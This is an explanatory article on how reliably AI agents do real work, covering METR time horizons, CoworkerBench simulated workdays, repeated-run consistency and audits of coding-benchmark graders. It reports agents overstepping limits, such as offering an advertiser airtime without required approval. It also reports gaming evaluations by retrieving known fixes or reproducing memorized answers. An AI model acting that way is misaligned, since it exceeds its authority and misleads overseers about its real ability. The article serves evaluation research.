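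The graders had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They estimated how long the work would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The models reached that standard in 60% of the 60,845 ratings.

Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, as METR does, and found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they ran the same analysis on METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. METR's own slope is steeper still, probably because METR fits each model separately. Its average of 0.6 per doubling is about 2.0 per tenfold increase, which would reduce 60% to 17%.

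If this flat slope is right, giving models shorter tasks doesn't make them dependable. By late 2025, the leading models in the study succeeded on about 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, but they reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Gaining those 10 points therefore required tasks about 18 times shorter. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve, the same gain requires tasks only 1.7 times shorter. The models in this study were moderately unreliable on nearly everything, unlike the models METR described, which were dependable on short tasks and failed on long ones.

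The slope was nearly as flat for computer and mathematical occupations, at 0.29, so the difference between software and other work doesn't fully explain the contrast with METR. The slope was 0.14 for office and administrative support, and in about half of the job families Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, just under 50%, but longer legal tasks were no harder than shorter ones.

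Mertens and colleagues checked whether their slope might be misleadingly flat compared with METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take seconds, only reduced METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates could hide a steeper slope, but only if the typical estimate were off by a factor of 5.5. Combining 41 models didn't explain the flat slope either, because the curves for individual models were also fairly flat. They think the slopes more likely differ because METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much of the work in their own sample is open-ended.

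The study's design may also explain part of the difference. Each prompt was about 150 words long and contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening a file or asking anyone a question. A job may take ten hours mainly because someone has to collect records and get answers from colleagues, but these prompts already included that information. Graders also judged the answers by reading them, which is a weaker check than using them. Random mistakes in their ratings would further weaken the measured link between task length and failure. The study is closer to a test of drafting than of carrying out a job, so it doesn't show that agents would do nearly as well on ten-hour projects as on one-hour ones. It does count against the idea that models are reliable on any task that is short enough.

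### Criticisms of METR's tasks and timings

METR's steep slope depends on which tasks fall at each length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where the best models' horizons fell during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and on none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them from hacking contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, the model failed in that group because of the tasks' subject, but the failures appear in METR's curve as an effect of length.

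METR's researchers largely accept that the set was too small. Kwa writes that it was adequate at first but became a problem as horizons grew. When METR (2026) used its enlarged set for the newer models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. In reply to the essay, another METR researcher wrote that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because other curves produce it too.

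METR itself published most of the criticisms of its tasks' realism. Its paper acknowledges that a program scores every task, that none involves working with other people or agents, and that few penalize a single mistake. Kwa adds that AI companies can train their models on anything a program can grade, so a gradable benchmark will tend to overstate performance at work unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' training exercises. A larger set of tasks wouldn't solve this problem.

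Witkin mainly criticizes the human timings. By his count, METR had about three successful attempts per task, from engineers recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to go slowly. METR also offered bonuses for speed, but he argues that most people could not expect to win one. He also cites METR's finding, from recordings of 50 attempts, that on the shortest tasks people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

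Some of METR's choices shorten its estimates of task length instead. It based them on successful attempts only, so a task that defeats most people can look shorter than it is. It also used geometric means, and Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. Witkin complains that METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the timings. This is true of the error band on METR's best-known chart, but elsewhere in the paper METR varied the timings at random and found that the trend barely changed.

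Witkin worries more about systematic errors than random ones. He suspects that specialists would cut the time for long tasks by more than the time for short ones, which would mean METR has exaggerated how fast horizons are growing. Kwa replies that task lengths vary by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even such errors would have little effect on the doubling time. But he passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR has no human timings for most of its longest tasks and so could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

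In its replies, METR defends the growth rate, which is what it most wanted to measure, but the replies don't help much in predicting the outcome of a single job. A trend can hold across six years of models even if task length is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete a particular one-hour task.

### Length or the kind of task

All these studies compare different tasks, so none can separate the effect of length from the effects of other features of long tasks. METR's set has very few tasks that are both short and messy. METR also would not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The long tasks in METR's set are therefore long partly because their steps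 depend on one another.

METR once changed a task and compared the results directly. The original task was to find a fact in a report stored among many files. In the altered version, METR gave the folders and files meaningless names and no longer told the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely. This result comes from only one task.

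Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope is steep or flat depending on how quickly the number of dependent steps grows as a task gets longer. A debugging job that takes ten times as long may contain many more steps that each have to be right before the next can work, while a training manual that takes ten times as long may just have more chapters, and a mistake in one needn't spoil the others. If they are right, giving an agent a shorter job makes it more reliable only if the shorter job has fewer steps that depend on each other. This explanation would fit the results, but it remains a conjecture because neither group counted the dependent steps in its tasks.

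## Experiments that repeat the same task

When an agent succeeds on one task and fails on another, the cause could be the task's length, its subject or something nobody measured. Running the same task several times removes much of that doubt. If an agent succeeds on the first run and fails on the second, the task's length can't be the reason, because it hasn't changed.

Most benchmarks report only average accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can't distinguish an agent that solves the same half of the tasks every time from one that has a 50% chance on every task. A user can learn which tasks the first agent is good for and give it only those, but has to check everything the second one does.

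Two measures can show how consistently an agent solves the same tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves in every run. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, it solves the task at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Over three runs, an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task has an expected pass@3 of 87.5% and pass^3 of 12.5%. In an example from the essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in four runs, but only a 41% chance of succeeding in all four.

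The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out a good run. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can start three agents and keep a version that passes, so pass@3 is a fair guide. It is less useful for an assistant that sends emails as it writes them, because nobody can choose the best of three.

### A hundred simulated workdays

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday office work. The agent takes a job in a fictional organization for one day. It has mail, files, the documents a new hire would receive, and usually chat and a calendar. Other language models play its colleagues, who have their own roles, authority and aims and send it work throughout the day. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 seconds of simulated time, so it can miss a deadline by working in the wrong order or waiting too long, but not because the model runs slowly.

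The 100 workdays cover 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing and logistics. Together they have 566 checks, each describing something the agent must or must not do. A language model grades the record of each day, and the agent passes the day only if it meets every check. Barres and colleagues ran eleven models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on each day.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, solved 68.2% of the days on a single run. Of the 94 days for which it had three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If its chance were 68.2% on every day and the runs were independent, those figures would be about 97% and 32%. The table gives the results for the five best models, followed in parentheses by the figures that equal chances across days would produce.

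| Model, at its highest effort | Single run | At least once in three | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% (97%) | 50.0% (32%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% (92%) | 36.0% (19%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% (91%) | 40.0% (17%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% (88%) | 40.0% (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% (85%) | 24.0% (10%) |

All five models solved fewer days at least once, and more days every time, than they would have with the same chance of success on every day. Some days are therefore much easier for a model than others, as with GPT-5 on METR's tasks. But these differences don't fully explain the results, because GPT-6.2 Astra still solved 34% of the days in some attempts but not in others. That share would have been about 65% if its chance of success were the same on every day, and zero if its success depended only on the task.

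GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly halfway between those extremes. Two of its runs on the same day had the same result 77.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% by chance. These rates imply that after one success, the agent has about an 84% chance of succeeding if it repeats that day. After one failure, it has about a 36% chance. One success is evidence that the agent can do a job, but an 84% chance is too low for a user to stop checking its work.

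Three runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, so with more runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably fail at least once on some of the days it solved every time.

In the bottom two rows of the table, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar single-run scores but differ in consistency. Opus 5.5 solved more days at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved many more on every run. With 100 days, luck may account for some of this gap. The gap matters to someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised, but neither a single-run score nor a time horizon at 50% or 80% would show it.

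The result doesn't seem to be specific to the harness that Barres and colleagues built. They also tested Devin, Cognition's commercial agent, running Opus 5.5. It solved 35.0% of the days on a single run, 63.6% at least once and 11.1% every time.

Agents have improved quickly at this work. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 20.3% of the days on a single run and 10.0% of them on every run. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than seven months later, the number of days solved on every run was five times as high.

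### Technical and organizational difficulty

CoworkerBench's tasks are simple in one sense, since the agent mostly updates schedules, answers messages and keeps records. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty in such work. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. In the paper's example, a human resources employee must determine the official start dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom disagree or hold confidential information.

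Most benchmarks settle these matters before the agent starts. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives the bug report and the code and doesn't need permission to change anything. Of the 522 prominent benchmarks the paper examines, only 118 (23%) claim to include any organizational feature. Those that do mostly use written policies or documents that the agent must reconcile, and almost none involve working with colleagues.

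In CoworkerBench, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks on average and 69.7% of the organizational ones. Every model did worse on the organizational checks at every effort level. The three strongest configurations (a model at a particular effort level) failed 305 runs on days that had both kinds of check, and in 79% of those runs they passed all the technical ones. A language model sorted the checks into the two groups and a researcher corrected the labels, so the exact percentages depend on some judgment calls. But Barres and colleagues also grouped the checks in several other ways, and the gap remained each time.

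On one of the days, the agent works as a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show in which an advertiser had bought time. The agent has to rebuild the schedule and tell everyone affected, but it may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. This rule is in the advertiser's contract, which the agent has in its files. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check on one of its three runs. On the other two it offered the advertiser airtime without approval, and on one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had read the email.

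A worker who made this mistake two times in three would need supervision, even though the schedules were fine. An ordinary automated grader would also miss the mistake if it checked only the finished schedule.

### Acting and holding back

More reasoning helped agents take required actions more than it helped them avoid forbidden ones. When the nine models that ran at two levels of effort used the higher level, failures fell 30% on checks that require an action, from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100, but only 10% on checks that forbid one, from 27.9 to 25.1. The contrast is less certain when measured within individual days, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance.

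A likely reason is that extra effort makes agents more persistent. At the higher effort level, they took up to 3.8 times as many turns, and failures such as signing off early or waiting past a deadline fell the most, by about half. Persistence doesn't help an agent that doesn't realize an action is off limits.

Some evidence suggests that the models don't recognize the problem. Barres and colleagues gave five of them the records of 446 runs, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five approved most of the failed runs. All five approved both days on which GPT-6.2 Astra made its unauthorized offer, every time they read the records. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the offer but reasoned that the slot was the agent's to schedule. An agent that starts from that belief can still send the email even if it reasons for much longer.

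Agents did worst on checks of discretion and fairness, passing 61.3% of the organizational ones. Their most common failure on these was refusing to share a secret in a way that revealed it. General ability was also a poor guide to which models could keep a confidence. Across 15 models, Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the pass rate on checks of keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. The lower figure rests on just 36 checks, the ones on which human reviewers and the grading model agreed least.

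### How far to trust a simulated office

Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals take the agent's place on 36 of the days. People working alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. With an AI assistant, they met about 60% and passed 24%. These figures probably understate what people can do, because the company was new to them and the clock ran eight times faster than real time. An agent loses no more simulated time reading a long contract than reading a short note.

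Even so, the human results suggest that the agents' failures are not unique to machines. On the checks that allow a direct comparison, the average agent scored 95% on technical work, against 69% for people, and 57% on discretion, against 56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than people on both. No participant did the same workday three times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 50%. Participants also overestimated their own scores by an average of 27 percentage points. Yet only two of the 55 people who answered the final survey would trust an AI to do such a day unchecked.

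The choice of tasks lowered the agents' scores. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept 100 that at least one of four models had failed at least once. This excluded days that all four models handled every time, so the share of ordinary office days an agent can be trusted with could be much higher than 50%. The selection may also have put those four models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used in it, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But selection can't explain why the same agent passes a day on one attempt and fails it on another.

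Random grading errors account for little of the agents' inconsistency. The grading model marked 1,057 runs three times each and reached the same verdict every time on 98.1% of them. Its remaining mistakes seem to favor the agents. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 73 runs that the model had passed, and they failed eight of those.

The simulated colleagues are a bigger source of uncertainty. A model generates most of what they say, so two runs of the same day are never quite identical, and an agent may give in on one run because the simulated manager pressed harder. Real offices vary in the same way, but perhaps not by the same amount. Barres and colleagues replaced the model that played the colleagues and found no significant change in the average scores of three agents, but the test used only 30 days and could have missed changes of several points. One agent also passed a noticeably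 different set of days after the change.

Real colleagues may be less patient than simulated ones, or quicker to notice a mistake. Participants found the simulated staff terse and formal, and the rules about hierarchy stricter than at their own workplaces, so people in a more relaxed office might not object to some of the failures. Each task also lasts a single day, so the results don't show whether an agent that stayed in the job for months would learn from the sales manager's first complaint or make the same offer to the next advertiser.

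### Reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, take a broader view of reliability, which they borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrives in a different format.
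- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules such as protecting personal data, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

The study measured these with twelve metrics for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. The study left out the other 24 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats.

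Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Their overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules and gave better estimates of how often they would succeed, but their results were not much more consistent from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

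The study's definition of consistency helps explain this last result. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A model that goes from always failing a task to solving it four times in five has become much more useful, but its consistency score has dropped by almost two-thirds.

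Applied to CoworkerBench, the same formula could mislead a buyer. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.70. Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would score 0.83 despite solving only 8% of the days every time, because it failed most of the others every time. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to measure reliability separately from ability, since an agent that always fails at something is at least predictable. But under this definition, consistency can improve slowly while the number of tasks an agent can be trusted with, which pass^k measures, grows quickly.

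Consistency should then rise again as agents approach a perfect score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found this on CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result from it. After the researchers repaired or replaced faulty tasks, the best agent solved all 39, and the next four each missed one. The researchers then ran five agents five more times each, using OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed. However, five agents are a small sample, and an average success rate of 93% leaves little room for inconsistency. Saturation can therefore indicate reliability, but only on tasks like those in the benchmark and under the same conditions.

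Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks in each of two harnesses, but its results differed on 12 of them. A company that changed its harness and saw the same average might conclude that nothing had changed, while its staff found that nearly a third of their familiar tasks now had different results.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents helped people with this kind of work. Five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent that used GPT-5.4. They took about 2.1 times as long without the agent, which did all the work in 19 of 25 sessions. The trial measured only speed, because there were no verified answers to check the results against. It was also very small, and the researchers themselves were the participants. Still, in this case high scores on a saturated benchmark did carry over to real help with the same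 kind of task.

### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

On CORE-Bench, none of the five agents appeared to be better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This makes inconsistency a bigger problem, because people can't rely on an agent to identify the runs they need to check. The agents succeeded on 93% of the repeated runs, but when asked afterward how confident they were, they gave an average of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when they had run into error messages, even though those errors had nothing to do with whether the final answer was right.

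Rabanser and colleagues had more encouraging results on calibration, which is how closely a model's average confidence matches its average success rate. Newer models were better calibrated, and Claude models did particularly well. But an agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which tasks failed. To help the user find the failures, the agent has to be less confident when it fails than when it succeeds. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench, but on GAIA they had not improved noticeably and a few of the latest were worse.

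### Reworded requests and failing tools

Unlike a benchmark, people don't repeat instructions in exactly the same words. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) tested agents on 20 invented tasks, such as booking a meeting, finding the cheapest flight or processing an order, and then rewrote the instructions without changing the goal. The heavier rewrites also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, meaning that failures rose from 5 to 19 in 160 runs.

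Gupta also made the agents' tools fail on purpose. Agents succeeded on 98.8% of runs when a tool took too long to respond. They did worst, at 93.8%, when a service temporarily refused further requests, because they sometimes gave up instead of waiting and trying again. These figures differ by only four runs out of 80. Each configuration ran only twice, and both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are long outdated.

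The larger study by Rabanser and colleagues supports the general pattern with newer models. Most agents did nearly as well when tools failed or data formats changed, but their sensitivity to wording varied a lot from model to model. The latest models handled rewording modestly better. This matters at work because a person who hands over the same job every week will rarely describe it in the same words, and may not suspect that the wording changed the result.

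### Twenty edits to one document

People often delegate several edits to the same file. Someone might ask an agent to reorganize a set of accounts, then convert the currency, then add categories, without rereading the whole file each time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested what happens to documents edited this way. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real files from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

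The researchers chose edits that can be reversed, so they didn't need reference answers. In one task, the model splits a nonprofit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and has to merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original. A program written for each field then compares the result with the original by meaning. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms makes no difference. Ten of these round trips add up to 20 edits.

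By the end, the three best models had lost an average of about 25% of the content by these scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 models was about half.

About 80% of the damage came from single round trips in which the score dropped by at least 10 points, while many other round trips were almost perfect. GPT-5.4 made an error that large on the first round trip in 13.9% of cases. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, 78% of the documents would have had at least one such error by the tenth, but only 55% did. As with the simulated workdays, the risk seems to be concentrated in certain cases. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits has some reason for confidence, but not enough, because Laban and colleagues found that the score after two edits poorly predicted the score after 20. GPT-5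 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 finished at 48% and Kimi K2.5 at 64%.

The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the stronger ones more often altered it, which is harder to notice in a long file.

The method has limits. People seldom ask for an edit and then its exact reverse, but half of the edits here were reversals. In the main experiment, the models also rewrote whole files without using tools, which makes accidental changes more likely. Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four OpenAI models that could edit files and run code, and all four did slightly worse, with GPT-5.4 scoring 68.3%. The harness was basic, though, and a better one might help. The newest models in the study date from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before that, so those released since probably do less damage.

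Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it kept at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met it (17 of 19). A programmer could trust most of these models with repeated edits to a Python file and still find that they damaged the company's accounts when given the same kind of work.

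## Audits of coding benchmarks and their graders

METR's horizons and the scores on SWE-bench Verified both depend on a program that checks whether each run succeeded. A model's score can be too low if the program rejects correct code, and too high if the program accepts wrong code or the model has already seen the answers. Only the problems that raise scores can help explain why agents with high scores disappoint people at work.

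### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before it stopped publishing scores on the benchmark in February 2026. It chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

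That percentage applies only to tasks on which o3 often failed. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is already more than Epoch's estimate of 5 to 10%. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks.

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, a user of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it, asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The request never mentions the name, so an agent that adds the feature correctly but calls its function something else will fail.

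Another 26 tasks had tests that checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, the maintainers of SymPy, an algebra library, had fixed three problems with one function in a single change, and the tests cover all three. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

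If no model could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a model that knows a project's naming conventions might well choose `get_annotation`. But OpenAI began to suspect another explanation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

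### Answers in the training data

One of the 31 was a Django task whose tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1, so the model evidently had information about versions later than the one it was repairing.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test how much GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, original fix and tests, and could use up to 15 turns to prompt the other model for memorized details. Another model rated how much each response revealed, and a further model checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not disclosed the solution.

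All three models reproduced some of the material from memory. GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix for a Django login function when given part of one sentence. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Given only the label of the username task, django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the change from a dollar sign to `\Z` and the correct line numbers.

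Contamination also helps models pass faulty tests. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, which a model working out its own solution would have to guess. This could explain how scores rose above 84%.

The size of contamination's effect on scores is less clear. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it published examples of contamination without estimating how many points contamination adds. A model that remembers a fix might have found it unaided, especially a fix as small as the username repair.

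### Answers within reach during the test

An agent can also find the answer during the test if the known fix is online or in the project's history. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, because the agent uses information it would not have in real work, where nobody has fixed the bug yet. Researchers can measure this more directly by blocking access to the fix and running the test again.

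In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested models on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, a company that sells coding tools. When the models could not access the known fixes, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newest Claude models.

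A model that audited the runs judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Blocking access to the fixes lowered its score by 14 points, or only about a sixth of its successes, so it could probably have solved most of the tasks where it retrieved the fix without copying. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate than the 63% of how much copying inflated the score. It is still approximate, because the stricter set-up also blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

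### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find lenient tests, because it looked at tasks that a model often failed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched all 500 tasks for such tests. They had a language model write extra tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They then had it write repairs that were subtly wrong but still passed, and add tests to catch those. This produced stronger tests for about half the tasks.

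Yu and colleagues used the new tests to regrade 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. The repairs came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. Nearly 20% of them (2,184) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

One of the tasks concerns the Django code that opens a PostgreSQL database. The code gives the password to another program, which accepts only text. The maintainers' version converts the password to text first, in case someone has stored it as a number. Twenty-five of the agents' repairs omitted this step but still passed the original tests, because those tests used only a text password.

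However, Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so the new test might itself be too wide by OpenAI's definition. Yu and colleagues had a model loosen tests that were tied too closely to the original fix, but the 20% figure still depends on judgments about what a brief request implies.

### What maintainers would merge

A repair can also work properly and still be unwelcome. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before merging. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each pull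 request.

To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would have an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

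After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. The adjusted gap may still be somewhat too large if the maintainers recognized some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason.

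The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so some of this difference may reflect that reviewer's taste.

Maintainers rejected pull requests that failed to solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. They accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's work than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of Opus 4's failures were less serious because the code passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

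These reasons matter to someone using an agent because a bug that the tests miss may cause damage months later, while a programmer can often fix a breach of the project's style with one sentence of feedback. METR gave the agents no chance to revise their work, though human contributors usually get one, and it thought better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. It therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier than usual.

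METR also used the results to calculate time horizons, with the benchmark's own estimates of how long each repair takes.

| Model | 50% horizon by automated tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizons are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, and METR trusts only the finding that the second column is much lower than the first. It has little evidence on whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

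The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Later models, which scored 95%, may write code that maintainers like better, so simply halving their score isn't justified.

### Tests, documentation and formatting

METR had made a similar comparison on larger tasks in August 2025. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The human solutions averaged more than 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed one run on each of 15 issues and found that none of the code was ready to merge.

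Four of those 15 runs passed the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work themselves. For all 15 runs, the average was 42 minutes. These are rough estimates by METR, not by the projects' maintainers.

The code's core functionality was correct in three of the four runs that passed, and most of the remaining work was on other things. All four runs lacked adequate tests for the new code, three lacked proper documentation and three had formatting problems. In one run, the agent had to write a function that performs an action on every item in a list. Its code was almost the same as the human version, but METR estimated that it needed another 30 minutes of work because the tests, documentation and formatting were inadequate.

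The two studies' results differ partly because METR treated missing tests differently. In August, METR expected agents to supply their own tests, and every run that passed the automated grader failed this requirement. In the later study, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The two projects in the August study are also large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules. A programmer working alone on a small project might have merged some of the same code.

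### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249.

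The faults include narrow tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests so lenient that an unfinished solution can pass. The engineers picked leniency as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Most of the other faults would lower a score.

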